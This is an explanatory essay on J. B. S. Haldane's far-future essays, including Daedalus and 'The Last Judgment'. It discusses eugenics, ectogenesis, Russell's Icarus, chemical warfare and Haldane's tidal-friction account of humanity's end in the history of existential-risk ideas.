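# J. B. S. Haldane's far-future essays and the history of existential-risk thinking

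## Who was J. B. S. Haldane, and why did he write about humanity's future?

John Burdon Sanderson Haldane (1892–1964) was a British biologist who helped found the mathematical study of evolution and became one of the best-known science writers of his day. Two of his popular essays concern the future of humanity. In *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (1923), he asked whether people could survive the powers science was giving them. In "The Last Judgment", the closing piece of *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (1927), he imagined the end of the Earth and what might come after it. Some historians of ideas place both essays near the start of a line of thought that leads to present-day worries about human extinction and hopes of redesigning the species.

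Most of the terms used in that line of thought came into use after Haldane's essays. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in 2002 for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use science to change and extend their own bodies and minds. According to the political theorists Bell and Taillandier in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), Haldane's friend Julian Huxley, also a biologist, popularised that word in the 1950s. But Haldane often used the word eugenics, which covers attempts to change a population's inherited traits by controlling who has children. Eugenics was so respectable in his youth that Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, welcomed the delegates to its first international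 congress.

### Career and politics

Haldane's father was an Oxford physiologist, and Haldane also began in physiology, though he never took a degree in it. He entered New College, Oxford, in 1911 on a mathematics scholarship, switched to Latin and Greek, and earned a first-class degree. Jobling (2012), in *The unexpected always happens*, notes that by 1912 he had already published a physiology paper with his father and C. G. Douglas on how haemoglobin takes up oxygen and carbon monoxide. In the First World War, Haldane fought on the front lines, was wounded by shrapnel and went to India to recover. He also voluntarily breathed chlorine in experiments on how to protect troops from gas. *Daedalus* opens with one memory from the fighting and one from India.

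After the war he taught physiology at New College, and in 1923 he became Reader in Biochemistry at Cambridge. His later posts were in heredity, first part-time at the John Innes Horticultural Institution from 1927, then in chairs at University College London from 1933 to 1957 (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026, *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*). He spent his last years in India, working with his wife, the biologist Helen Spurway, and took Indian citizenship in 1961.

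He went on experimenting on himself. One essay in *Possible Worlds* describes his attempt to make his own body acid for days at a time, to reproduce the breathlessness of late kidney disease and diabetes. He would have needed to drink a gallon and a half of dilute hydrochloric acid, but a pint was as much as he could stand. He knew that the body turns part of any acid it receives into ammonium chloride, and he reasoned that a reaction which stops part of the way can usually run backwards. So he ate about an ounce of ammonium chloride a day, and it released the acid inside him. Two doctors in Heidelberg read his paper and gave the salt to babies with tetany, a dangerous cramp of the limbs, face and windpipe that Haldane had not set out to treat. The cramps cleared up in a few hours.

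Haldane, R. A. Fisher and Sewall Wright joined Mendel's account of inheritance to Darwin's account of evolution through their work on genes in whole populations. In 1922 Haldane published what biologists now call Haldane's rule. If one sex is missing, rare or sterile among the offspring of a cross between two animal races, it is the sex with two different sex chromosomes (males in mammals, females in birds). *100 years of Haldane's rule* reports that the pattern holds almost everywhere in the animal kingdom, and in some plants. The larger problem was whether natural selection, acting on chance variations, could account for evolution in the time available. In 1927 Haldane called this "largely a matter of mathematics" and said that nobody yet knew the answer.

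Haldane was not yet a Communist in the 1920s. Bell and Taillandier describe him as returning from the war a committed socialist, while Aylward and colleagues call the 1920s his pre-Marxist period and date his Communism to the late 1930s. The essays support this. In *Daedalus* he credited Marx with a sound observation about industry but called Marx's solution "somewhat artificial". In "Science and Politics", another of the 1927 pieces, he described himself as a trade unionist with clear political sympathies, but argued that science was still too immature to guide politics at all. He guessed that psychologists would need another two or three centuries to become better at politics than politicians.

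### Haldane on eugenics

Haldane supported eugenics but disliked most of what eugenicists did with it. In 1913 he sat on the founding council of the Oxford University Eugenics Society. Oxford biologists of the time taught that heredity and environment jointly produce every visible trait, whereas Cambridge geneticists attributed traits almost entirely to heredity. Aylward and colleagues think Haldane kept the Oxford view.

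He set out his position most fully in his 1924 essay "Eugenics and Social Reform". He accepted the eugenics movement's central fear, writing that mental ability is strongly hereditary and that the poor were having more children than the rich. By his figures, a thousand married teachers under fifty-five had 95 children a year, while a thousand general labourers had 267. A footnote in the book concedes that these pre-war figures are "now greatly reduced". But he disagreed with the many eugenicists who opposed spending the money of the rich on the children of the poor. Haldane replied that people limit their families when they have property to hand on and school fees to pay, so a consistent eugenicist should want large estates broken up, good free schools, better housing, and knowledge of birth control among the poor.

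He also thought compulsory sterilisation would achieve little. If the state sterilised every "feeble-minded" person, he wrote, hundreds of generations would still pass before the inherited condition disappeared, because unaffected people carry most of it. In the same year Fisher, a lifelong eugenicist, calculated that sterilisation would cut the condition by 17.4 per cent in one generation and by over 40 per cent in three. The two claims look opposed, but the same arithmetic yields both. Suppose that a single recessive gene causes the condition, so that only people with two copies show it, and that people mate at random. If the gene's frequency is *q*, a share *q*² of the population has the condition. If none of those people have children, the frequency after *n* generations falls to *q*/(1 + *nq*). Start with one person in a hundred affected, so that *q* is 0.1, and the formula gives Fisher's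 17.4 per cent after one generation and 41 per cent after three. After a hundred generations it still leaves about one person in 12,000. Fisher was describing the start of the curve and Haldane its tail. (Geneticists have long since dropped the premise that one gene explains "feeble-mindedness".)

Parts of the essay are uncomfortable to read now. Haldane warned that "over-production of 'undermen'" endangered civilisation. He also discussed the birth and death rates of black Americans and of Indians coldly, and his sarcasm about white supremacists does not quite excuse this. Elsewhere in the same book, he compared much of what Americans did in the name of eugenics to what the Inquisition did in the name of the gospels.

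In the 1930s Haldane's opposition to the organised eugenics movement hardened. He travelled to the United States in 1932 for a genetics congress and, by one biographer's account, pointedly refused to attend the eugenics congress held around the same time. He still supported a limited form of eugenics that year. Bell and Taillandier quote him as wanting to prevent the birth of an "inevitably inefficient one per cent" and to encourage exceptionally able people to have children where the ability was known to be hereditary. In 1933 he warned students in London about Nazi ideas. His record as president of the Genetical Society is weaker. In 1934 a member asked the society to answer a Nazi official who had defined Jews by percentage of blood. Haldane sympathised in private, but feared that "more harm would be done by splitting the society than good by protesting". A motion to let the society's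 committee speak publicly on heredity lost by ten votes to five.

Historians have described Haldane in nearly opposite ways. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a 2025 history of debates over the new biology, counts him among the "prominent proponents of eugenics". Daniel Kevles, whose 1985 history of eugenics took its title from Haldane's remark about America, placed him in a left-wing vanguard that exposed the movement's bad science and class bias. Both descriptions are partly right, because Haldane attacked the movement's prejudice and poor genetics but kept its aim of breeding better people. That aim matters here because selective breeding is one of the main tools in his far-future essays.

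### Why he wrote for the public

Haldane explained why he wrote the essays in the preface to *Possible Worlds*. He wrote that the results of research had "always taken the public and the politicians completely by surprise", and he blamed this unpreparedness for much of the disorder of the post-war world. He warned that the same thing could happen again on a larger scale unless ordinary people tried to understand what was going on in laboratories. His other reason was that the public paid for some of those laboratories. He put the cost of one year's experiments on his own tetany at a four-millionth of the national revenue, and thought the money well spent. He wrote many of the essays on trains, and they ran in the *Daily Mail*, *Harper's Magazine* and more than a dozen other publications.

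"Always" is too strong, and the preface offers no evidence that surprise had caused the disorder, rather than the war itself or the peace that followed. In "The Future of Biology", Haldane himself laid down one general law of scientific forecasting, that the unexpected always happens, and concluded that time would make any detailed prediction look silly. If so, forecasts cannot prepare anyone for a particular discovery, but they might still get readers used to the idea that discoveries of that size are coming. This seems to be what he wanted. In the introduction to *Daedalus*, he defended his "undue and unpleasant emphasis on certain topics" by saying that people would not otherwise think about them.

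Haldane took such a long view partly because of geology. In "Some Dates" he recalled that twenty-five years earlier, physicists and geologists had put the Earth's age at no more than twenty million years. By 1927, scientists could use the decay of uranium into lead to measure back more than a thousand million years. A past that long makes it natural to ask how long the future might be, and Haldane was used to thinking about what selection can do to a species over many thousands of generations.

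### The Heretics, the book and the series

Haldane read *Daedalus* to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, on 4 February 1923. The linguist C. K. Ogden and others had founded the society in 1909 for the free discussion of religion. Cambridge students then had to attend chapel, and Humanists UK's *The Cambridge Heretics* describes the meetings as a vital release for many of them. The society admitted both women and men, and lasted until 1932. Ludwig Wittgenstein and the classicist Jane Harrison were among those who attended. It was a suitable audience for Haldane's claim, near the end of *Daedalus*, that "there can be no truce between science and religion".

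Ogden, who was still president, also advised the London publishers Kegan Paul, Trench, Trübner, and he arranged for them to print the paper, which Haldane had slightly expanded. The London edition came out in 1923, although scholars usually date the book to 1924. The eighth impression, of March 1928, lists a first edition of November 1923 and further impressions in March, April and July 1924. Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* also dates the book to the end of 1923. The customary 1924 date may come from that year's reprints or from the American edition.

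The book sold well enough to start an unplanned series. Max Saunders (2018), in *Post-War Imagination and the Narrative of (Future) History*, describes how Ogden began asking friends for companion volumes. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a gloomy reply, *Icarus*, and the publishers then advertised the books together as "To-day and To-morrow". The small volumes had board covers and sold for two shillings and sixpence each. By 1931 there were 110, by more than a hundred writers. Robert Graves wrote on swearing, Sylvia Pankhurst on international language, the astronomer James Jeans on the origin of the universe, and Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan, a future president of India, on civilisation. Some books replied to others, as Dora Russell's *Hypatia*, a defence of women's rights, did to Anthony Ludovici's *Lysistrata*.

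Saunders's *Imagined Futures* (2019) is the first substantial history of the series. Saunders calls the genre "speculative non-fiction", in which an author described the present state of a subject and then projected it forward, usually by fifty to a hundred years. Most contributors cared about how inventions would alter ordinary life. Many were still preoccupied with the war, and Saunders finds that they repeatedly imagined cities, usually London, being destroyed from the air. These disasters fell far short of human extinction, and few contributors looked far enough ahead to consider the fate of the species. The volume closest to Haldane in scale is *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), in which the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined people settling in space and giving up their bodies for machines.

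Four of Haldane's own writings bear most directly on human survival:

- *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* (1923), on what biology will do to human life and whether morality can keep pace.
- *Callinicus: A Defence of Chemical Warfare* (1925), his second book for the series, which argues from casualty figures that gas is less cruel than high explosive.
- "The Last Judgment" (1927), a history of the Earth's destruction as told some forty million years from now.
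- "Biological Possibilities for the Human Species in the Next Ten Thousand Years" (1963), a late symposium paper in which he took up the subject again in the nuclear age.

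## Did "Daedalus" expect humanity to survive its own science?

Near the end of *Daedalus*, Haldane wrote that we cannot tell whether humanity will survive its growing powers. He called the prospect hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers". Much of the essay explains why he thought people would have to make that adjustment, and why they might need one or two catastrophes first.

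"Daedalus" opens with two memories that set out the danger. In the first, a battle of 1915, masses of black and yellow smoke tear up the ground while a few men, and soon fewer, move about in the middle distance. They look like servants of the explosions. In the second, three guests at a dance in India look up at a new star, probably Nova Aquilae, which appeared in June 1918. The usual theory was that two stars had collided. Haldane suggested that it might instead be an inhabited world whose scientists had tried "a too successful experiment in induced radio-activity", the release of energy from atoms. (Astronomers now explain novae as nuclear explosions on a small, dense star that has drawn gas from a companion.) He was at least half joking, but his suggestion contains the gravest idea in the essay, that researchers might destroy a planet by accident.

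Haldane thought a sufficiently universal protest could still stop scientific research, but he did not expect one. He expected capitalists to protect scientists as geese that lay golden eggs, and rival nations to want the advantages of research even if they gave up war. Labour, the likeliest alternative, was the only British party with research in its programme. Even a worldwide collapse of civilisation, he thought, would probably only delay the problem by a few thousand years. These are reasons to expect research in general to continue, but they are less relevant to whether governments could agree to stop one dangerous line of it, a possibility he did not discuss.

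### Biological inventions

Haldane expected biology to change human life more than physics or chemistry would. He used "biological invention" to mean a new relationship between humans and other organisms, or between humans, that belongs to biology rather than to physics, psychology or ethics. He counted four from prehistory. Three were the domestication of animals, of plants, and of the fungi that make alcohol. The fourth, which he never quite named, turned men's sexual attention to women's faces and breasts. His own age had added contraception and the killing of bacteria.

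Such an invention, he wrote, "tends to begin as a perversion and end as a ritual". His best example is milk, a fluid that belongs between a mother and her young. People drink it or let it rot into cheese, and they notice how odd this is only if they imagine drinking the cow's other secretions. He named the essay after Daedalus because, in Greek myth, Daedalus helped a queen conceive the Minotaur by a bull, and the gods never punished him for it.

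The political scientist Rubin (2005), in *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, objects that Haldane offered no evidence that anyone ever found milk or beer revolting. Rubin is right, so only the two modern cases support Haldane's rule. Haldane also looked only at practices that had lasted, which cannot show how often the first disgust was justified. He did establish a weaker but still useful point, that disgust at a new practice is poor evidence that the practice is wrong.

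To illustrate the process, he wrote part of an essay that "a rather stupid undergraduate" will read to his supervisor in 150 years' time. The student explains that in 1940 a scientist called Selkovski made *Porphyrococcus fixator*, a purple alga that takes nitrogen from the air. In four days it enriched the soil as much as a crop of vetches does in a year, and it doubled wheat yields wherever a shortage of nitrogen had limited them. Food prices crashed and purely agricultural countries went bankrupt. This helped to cause "the disastrous events of 1943 and 1944", which the student never describes.

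In 1942 a strain of the alga escaped into the sea, turned the surface of the tropical Atlantic to jelly for two months, and badly disrupted Europe's weather. Then some of the plankton developed enzymes that could digest the jelly, and fish multiplied so much that even England could feed itself. The sea stayed purple, and the student finds it curious that it was ever blue.

In Haldane's story, this accident ends well because the plankton happen to adapt in time, not because of anything people do. He gives no reason why the jelly would otherwise have lasted only two months or stayed in the tropics.

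### Ectogenesis and the choice of parents

The student's other great invention is ectogenesis, the growing of a human embryo to birth outside the body. Dupont and Schwarz produce the first such child in 1951, from an ovary they took from the victim of an aeroplane accident and kept alive. Haldane included himself in the history as having grown rat embryos in serum for ten days in 1925 but got no further. The Pope and the Caliph condemn the practice in 1960. France, worried about its birth rate, has already adopted it, and by 1968 is producing 60,000 children a year this way. By the student's own time, fewer than 30 per cent of English children are "born of woman".

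Ectogenesis also lets society select a small proportion of men and women as ancestors of the next generation. The student reports startling gains, from more first-class music to fewer convictions for theft. He adds that without ectogenesis, civilisation would have collapsed because the "less desirable" were having more children. The student is a comic figure, but Haldane expressed much the same fear in his own name in his 1924 essay on eugenics.

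Haldane's numbers imply much harsher selection than he spelled out. In the student's day, an ovary lasts up to twenty years and yields one egg a month, and nine in ten eggs become children, so one ovary could produce up to 216 children. England and Wales had about 700,000 births a year in the mid-1920s. To supply 70 per cent of that number, laboratories would need new ovaries from only about 2,300 women a year, or roughly one woman in 150. Selection that strict would quickly change a strongly inherited trait, though it is unclear whether honesty is one.

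Haldane imagined voters choosing who would become parents. He suggested that in 300 years election posters might promise more musicians, more girls, or a prehensile tail for one's great-grandchildren. In *What is the Future of Civilisation?* (1925), a reviewer signing as W. T. H. in the *Socialist Standard* asked, "Desirable for what? Best for what?" He suspected that the "desirable" would turn out to be those who had done well under capitalism. Haldane had partly anticipated this problem, conceding that ectogenesis would be intolerable alongside the existing relations between classes and sexes. He also admitted to Victorian sympathies and hoped that family life might be spared.

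As of 2026, full ectogenesis of a human being is hypothetical. The best-known step towards it is the "biobag", in which a team in Philadelphia kept extremely premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in 2017. According to *Ectogenesis, gestational preferences and the social coercion argument*, which credits Haldane with coining the word "ectogenesis", some philosophers would rather call the biobag an artificial placenta and amniotic sac than an artificial womb. The device takes over partway through a pregnancy, whereas Dupont and Schwarz started with an egg.

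### War as a teacher

Haldane's hope for humanity rested on his argument that applied science magnifies an injustice until ordinary people can no longer bear it and put an end to it. Idealists had preached against war for centuries without effect. Chemists and aviation pioneers then made war so destructive that nations formed the League of Nations, which he saw as one possible nucleus of a world government. He thought converting the majority might take "another world-war or two", but that the next one would at least teach everybody, because nobody would be behind the front line.

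Haldane thought that most virtues are means between two extremes, so they depend on quantity, and a change in the scale of human power can make a good action bad. Resignation in an epidemic was once a religious virtue, but it is an offence now that people understand hygiene. Patriotism was fairly harmless until weapons improved. Morality therefore has to be revised as human power changes, and Haldane wanted people to treat their moral codes as provisional.

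The next world war came in 1939, and Haldane was right that civilians would not be safe behind the front line. Governments responded by founding the United Nations, which is stronger than the League of Nations was but much weaker than a world state. So the horror of war did move people toward world government, but even tens of millions of deaths did not move them as far as he hoped.

It also works only on evils that hurt. Rubin asks how people will recognise an evil if science keeps changing the standards they judge by. War is easy to recognise as an evil, because bombing is painful under any moral code. The objection is serious for ectogenesis. The student admits that the old family life had its merits, but he is quite content and would be just as content if the change had been a terrible mistake. If people get used to everything, they may also get used to something that is slowly destroying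 them.

Haldane accepted that the lesson might destroy those it was meant to teach. He wrote that there was "a fair chance" that the next war would make world organisation impossible. Humanity would then probably have to wait a couple of thousand years for another opportunity, a delay that a geologist would think negligible. Humans had taken 250,000 years to outgrow the hunting pack and would not need as long to outgrow the nation.

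This is the weakest step in the essay. Haldane gave no basis for the figure of two thousand years. Elsewhere in *Daedalus* he wrote that coal and oil would last only some centuries, so a second industrial civilisation might have to start without them. He proposed replacing them with metal windmills across the country that would store surplus power as liquid hydrogen, but building these would require a good deal of industry.

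More importantly, he assumed that survivors always get another try. If each attempt at world organisation had an even chance of failing in a great war, and one such war in ten killed everybody, humanity would have about a one in eleven chance of dying out before it succeeded. These numbers are only illustrative, but the chance falls to zero only if no war could kill everybody, and Haldane's own example of an exploding star suggests that one could.

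Readers in the 1920s disagreed about how optimistic the essay was. The publishers printed favourable reviews at the front of the book's eighth impression. There, McCabe, of the *Literary Guide*, finds "the optimism of youth", while Dean Inge, of the *Morning Post*, warns that some of the predictions will shock conventional morality. W. T. H. thought Haldane "only cautiously optimistic" and read him as predicting a gloomy immediate future, with the first signs of a scientific dawn some 25 years off. This is probably the fairest of these descriptions.

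### Russell's reply

Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, treated *Daedalus* as an attractive picture of science promoting human happiness. *Daedalus* is darker than that, but his objection does not depend on this description. He feared that science would serve whoever already held power. In his view, science had changed people's circumstances without changing their instincts. He compared people to dogs, which overeat because wolves once needed a fierce hunger to survive. The dangerous instinct in people was rivalry. He thought the great industrialists and nations no more wanted to cooperate for profit than two football teams want to take turns scoring.

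Russell then wrote that scientists who imagine a eugenic state assume that people like themselves will administer it, when in practice it would fall to the average official. He expected governments to begin by sterilising the "imbecile", a power he thought most desirable, and to end by treating opposition as proof of imbecility. Prime ministers and bishops might father half the next generation. Once physiologists could control emotion through the glands, the state could use injections to give the children of rulers a disposition to command and the children of workers a disposition to obey. Socialist speeches would not be able to overcome the effects of the injections.

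This challenges the assumption Haldane relied on most, that the average person would turn on an evil once it became unbearable. If rulers can shape what the average person thinks, at first through schools and newspapers and later through the glands, an injustice can grow very large without anyone turning on it. Haldane had mentioned using the same glands to control passions and to treat "perverted instincts" without prison, but he did not ask who would control the treatment.

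Russell also wanted a world government, but he was even less hopeful than Haldane about how it would come about. He expected one group, perhaps the United States, to impose it by force. He thought it would be cruel at first, then soften as its rulers grew secure and lazy. This conflicts with the rest of his essay, because rulers who could make people obedient by injection would have little reason to restore democracy. He concluded that "only kindliness can save the world", and that people who knew how to produce kindliness would not do so unless they were already kind. He ended by suggesting that the collapse of civilisation might be better than an American empire as sterile as Rome's.

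Rubin thinks this is too cynical and points out that Russell's own example counts against it. Early Quaker shopkeepers refused on principle to haggle, customers liked this, and the shopkeepers grew rich. So a kind or honest impulse need not always lose to rivalry. But the example shows only that such impulses sometimes succeed, and Russell worried about what happens when they do not govern the people in charge.

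### Brave New World

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), officials like those Russell feared control the technique Haldane imagined for growing babies outside the womb. The World State grows its citizens in a hatchery and sorts them into five castes, from Alphas, who do the thinking, to Epsilons, who do the dirtiest work. Technicians stunt the lower castes by giving their embryos less oxygen, and they split single eggs into dozens of identical workers. Nurses then train the children to be happy with their lot. Haldane's selectors use the technique to improve everybody by choosing the best parents they can find, but it works just as well for Huxley's rulers, who need most people to be stupid.

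It is harder to say how much Aldous Huxley owed to Haldane. Rubin sees "little question" that Haldane's work influenced the novelist's brother Julian, whom he calls a great critic of technological progress. He almost certainly means Aldous, since Julian welcomed such progress, but he offers no evidence for either brother. Aldous certainly knew Haldane, having lodged with Haldane's parents as a student in Oxford. But a character in Aldous's first novel, *Crome Yellow* (1921), predicts state incubators full of "gravid bottles" and the end of the family, more than a year before Haldane spoke to the Heretics. Aldous therefore did not get the basic idea from *Daedalus*, though he may have taken from it the laboratory detail and the sense that biologists were seriously working towards such a thing.

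### A defence of gas

Two years after *Daedalus*, Haldane (1925) defended chemical weapons in *Callinicus* as more humane than the alternatives. By his figures, mustard gas caused 150,000 casualties in the British army. Fewer than 4,000 of them died, or about one in forty, and about 700 became permanently unfit. Shells killed about one in three of their casualties. Haldane had himself been wounded, buried alive and gassed to the point of unconsciousness, and he thought a septic shell wound was much the worst of these. Yet at the Washington Conference the great powers had agreed not to use mustard gas on each other, while keeping bayonets and incendiary bombs. He compared the soldiers who approved of this to the Chevalier Bayard, a knight who was courteous to captured swordsmen but ordered captured musketeers to be killed.

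Haldane did not claim that all gas was mild. At least a quarter of the 20,000 or more British casualties of the early gas clouds died, many after days of struggling for breath. This weakens his case because it shows how much the later low death rate depended on masks and training. The ratio also doesn't measure total suffering. An army that uses gas as well as shells causes more suffering than one that uses shells alone, and Haldane himself expected armies to use both. He dismissed wartime predictions that mustard gas would cause cancer, but only seven years had passed, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer now lists it as a human carcinogen. The clearest evidence comes from factory workers exposed to it for long periods. A ban may also be worth keeping even if it is illogical, because almost everyone recognises the line between gas and other weapons, and governments would find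 it hard to draw another one as clear.

Haldane called *Callinicus* somewhat of a parable. He thought that most applications of science, like mustard gas, can be abused but often turn out well once people get over an initial irrational objection. In this respect the book follows *Daedalus* closely, but the two differ on war. *Daedalus* holds that war must become unbearable before people will abolish it, which implies that a gentler weapon should delay abolition. It also calls patriotism "a world-devouring conflagration", whereas in *Callinicus* Haldane preferred his own country to win. He argued in his defence that good intentions had never prevented wars any more than prayer had prevented plagues, and that wars would continue until someone studied their causes scientifically. That is a reasonable case for making the next war less cruel, but it gives up the idea that people will abolish war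 because of its cruelty.

Reviewers admired the book but found it unsettling. The Spectator's *This Week's Books* (1925) called it "still more brilliant" than *Daedalus* and noted its ironic detachment. A week later, the magazine's *Chemical Warfare* (1925) called it "a gruesome book". Aylward and colleagues report that Stephen Jay Gould, who wrote an essay on Haldane's defence of gas, found the word "enigmatic" in every description of Haldane he had read.

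One passage of *Callinicus* returns to the exploding star. Haldane wrote that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity from "complete and peremptory annihilation". He was not worried, because he thought this was very far off. Physicists could only fire particles at atoms and hope for a hit, which he compared to trying to open a safe by shooting keys at it from a mile away. He guessed that people would be taking holidays on the Moon before anyone solved the problem. His reasoning was sound for the physics of 1925, but it assumed that experimenters would have to hit every nucleus themselves. In a chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. Physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, less than eighteen years after the book appeared and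 more than 25 years before anyone walked on the Moon.

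## How does humanity end in "The Last Judgment", and how does it escape?

Four years after *Daedalus*, Haldane turned from wars and laboratories to the end of the Earth in "The Last Judgment", which he wrote for *Harper's Magazine*. In the essay, most of humanity dies because it has used up the planet's spin as a source of power. A small group escapes to Venus, but only by breeding itself into a form that Haldane did not much like.

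### Accidents and the Moon

Haldane first considered astronomical disasters. A shrinking star must spin faster, and he thought it could eventually split in two like a bursting flywheel. The Sun rotates about once every four weeks and would have to rotate in less than an hour to split, but James Jeans had suggested that its interior might be spinning much faster than its surface. Astronomers have since used vibrations of the Sun's surface to measure its internal rotation, and found that most of the interior rotates at about the same rate as the outside. Haldane also thought the Sun might explode, as some apparently similar stars had done for reasons nobody then knew. The Sun cannot become an ordinary nova, because it has no companion star.

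Haldane underestimated the danger from comets and other stray bodies. He inferred that nothing more than a few miles across could have hit the continents in the last few hundred million years, and he thought a collision that would devastate much of the Earth was enormously improbable. His size limit was about right, but the asteroid that hit Mexico 66 million years ago was only about six miles across, and it wiped out roughly three-quarters of all species.

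A heavy body might also pass close enough to drag the Earth out of its orbit. Haldane put the odds against this at more than a thousand to one for the next million years. His evidence was that the planets' orbits are orderly and nearly circular, so nothing can have disturbed them much for a very long time. He did not show his working, but a thousand million years without such an event is a thousand periods of a million years, which gives roughly his figure. This kind of reasoning can understate the risk, because nobody is left to study the record of a less lucky planet. Haldane partly avoided this problem by using the orbits of all the planets.

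Haldane's largest error was about the Sun's lifetime. He wrote that it would shine for at least a trillion years, and the danger he considered was that it might cool. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and has fuel for roughly another five billion. It also brightens as it ages, and will probably make the Earth too hot for oceans in about a billion years.

This correction changes the order of Haldane's dangers. He called all of these events accidents, comparable to his own death in a railway crash, but he thought the Moon would return and break up as surely as his body would wear out. By his figures, the natural process would take 50 billion years to make the day as long as the month, and only then could the Moon begin to return. There would be time for this if the Sun lasted a trillion years, but the Sun will swell and die long before the Moon could start back.

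Haldane could imagine the human race in forty million years, because his ancestors forty million years ago were already mammals, probably monkeys. But four hundred million years ago they were primitive fish, and he could not imagine a change of that size in his descendants. So he looked for something people might do that would speed up the Moon's approach and make the catastrophe happen sooner.

### Spending the Earth's spin

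He found it in tidal friction, by which the tides slow the Earth's spin. The Moon's gravity raises a bulge of water on the near side of the Earth and another on the far side. The Earth turns faster than the Moon orbits, so it carries these bulges slightly ahead of the Moon. The Moon pulls back on the nearer bulge, which slows the Earth, and the bulge pulls the Moon forward into a wider orbit. The day now lengthens by about two thousandths of a second a century, and the Moon moves away by nearly four centimetres a year.

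Eventually the day and the month become equal. The Sun's tides keep slowing the Earth until it rotates more slowly than the Moon orbits it. The tidal bulges that the Moon raises on the Earth then trail behind the Moon and pull it back, so it sinks towards the Earth. When it is close enough, the Earth pulls so much harder on the Moon's near side than on its far side that the Moon breaks up.

In the story, people burn all their coal and oil within a few centuries. Rivers supply too little power and winds are intermittent, so they build engines driven by the tides. A federated world of twelve thousand million people heats large parts of the planet and melts the ice of Greenland. Long afterwards, a broadcast to children on Venus gives the dates:

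| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 1,000,000 | Tide engines supply a million million horsepower |
| 5,000,000 | People live for about 3,000 years and feel almost no pain |
| 8,000,000 | The day is twice its old length |
| 17,846,151 | The day and the month are equal, at 48 old days |
| 25,000,000 | The Moon is back at its original distance and approaching |
| 36,000,000 | The Moon, at a fifth of that distance, raises the sea by some 200 metres about four times a year |
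| About 39,000,000 | The Moon breaks up, the oceans boil and rock buries the tropics |

Haldane believed that the numbers in this "myth" were correct. A rough estimate, not his own, agrees with them up to the year eight million. A spinning body's energy depends on the square of its speed, so doubling the length of the day, which halves the speed, would remove three-quarters of the Earth's rotational energy. That is about 1.6 × 10²⁹ of its 2.1 × 10²⁹ joules. Engines producing a million million (10¹²) horsepower, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ watts, would take about 7 million years to remove it. If they reached full output around the year one million, the day would double around the year eight million. Haldane put the Moon 20 per cent farther away by then, close to the figure of about 21 per cent given by conservation of angular momentum.

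He also gave a much larger figure, fifty million million (5 × 10¹³) horsepower by the year five million, but he called this power "available", whereas he wrote that people "utilized" the earlier amount. His dates work only if people left nearly all of the larger supply unused, because engines drawing all of it would stop the Earth's rotation in about 180,000 years, well before the year eight million. Even the smaller amount is about 200 times the rate at which the tides now lose energy, and Haldane left it to future engineers to say whether anyone could extract so much.

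### Why most people do nothing

By the year five million, people are happy and devote themselves to friendship, art, music and breeding flowers. They have stopped their own evolution, largely because they like the human shape. By the year 25 million, they realise that the Moon, and perhaps the Earth, will come to an end within a few million years, but most of them mind the death of their species less than their own. The Venusian narrator finds this typical of humans, noting that early humans ate and drank things they knew would shorten their lives, and that the inhabitants of an island in the North Atlantic were the first to mine coal, were the first to run out of it and vanished from history.

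Haldane blamed humanity's end on contentment, and the story makes his case look stronger than it is. People had more than seventeen million years in which they could have saved themselves by switching off the engines. The later settlers on Venus tap the heat inside their planet to avoid slowing its rotation, although the work kills some of them every year. The narrator attributes their foresight mainly to education and "daily propaganda", and partly to their genes. The story therefore gives a good reason to want more foresight, but a weaker reason to think that only a radically different kind of human could have it.

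### Breeding for Venus

Early attempts to leave the Earth fail. Explorers map the far side of the Moon and die there because they have no way back. Martians, who are blind to visible light, destroy the only two expeditions that reach Mars. Another 284 attempts fail before a crew on Venus lives long enough to report precisely on conditions there.

A few hundred thousand people then decide that humanity should live for ever even though its members die. Nobody alive could stand the heat and the shortage of oxygen on Venus, so they direct their own evolution by selecting the parents in each generation, though anyone may leave the programme. Within ten thousand years they have bred people who can live on a tenth of the Earth's oxygen with a body temperature six degrees higher. These people are unhappy. They no longer fit their surroundings, so disease and crime return, along with the temperaments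 of the saint and the soldier.

Ten thousand years is about 400 generations at twenty-five years each. In 1957 Haldane estimated that natural selection typically takes about 300 generations to replace one gene with another throughout a species. Breeders can select more harshly than nature usually does, and they can work on many existing variations at once, so the programme is not absurd. But it would have to bar a very large share of its volunteers from having children.

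Of 1,734 large projectiles that set out for Venus, 11 land safely. The first two crews die, and the next eight become the ancestors of the Venusians. The last crew arrives so late that its members can no longer have fertile children with the settlers, who use them for experiments.

Venus already has life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, and organisms on Earth generally use only one of the two. Venus's organisms consist mostly of the opposite forms, so the settlers can use them only as a source of fat, and some are dangerous. The third projectile to arrive therefore carries bacteria that laboratories on Earth spent ten thousand years making. The bacteria attack l-glucose, the mirror image of ordinary blood sugar, and help the settlers wipe out all the native life. The narrator describes this extermination in only a few sentences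 and expresses no regret. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror-image bacteria, if anyone made them, might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and researchers have since debated how to prevent their creation.

The real Venus has a surface temperature of about 465°C and some ninety times the Earth's air pressure, so no breeding programme could adapt people to it. In the story the settlers thrive there and form a super-organism, a society whose members act as parts of one living thing. They have a new sense that detects radio waves between 100 and 1,200 metres long. The community uses these wavelengths to speak to them, awake or asleep, and they cannot shut it out. They plan to resettle the Earth in about 35,000 years. They are also breeding people a tenth of their own height for Jupiter, selecting them in centrifuges that kill the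 unsuitable. After that they want to control all the matter in the galaxy that can support life.

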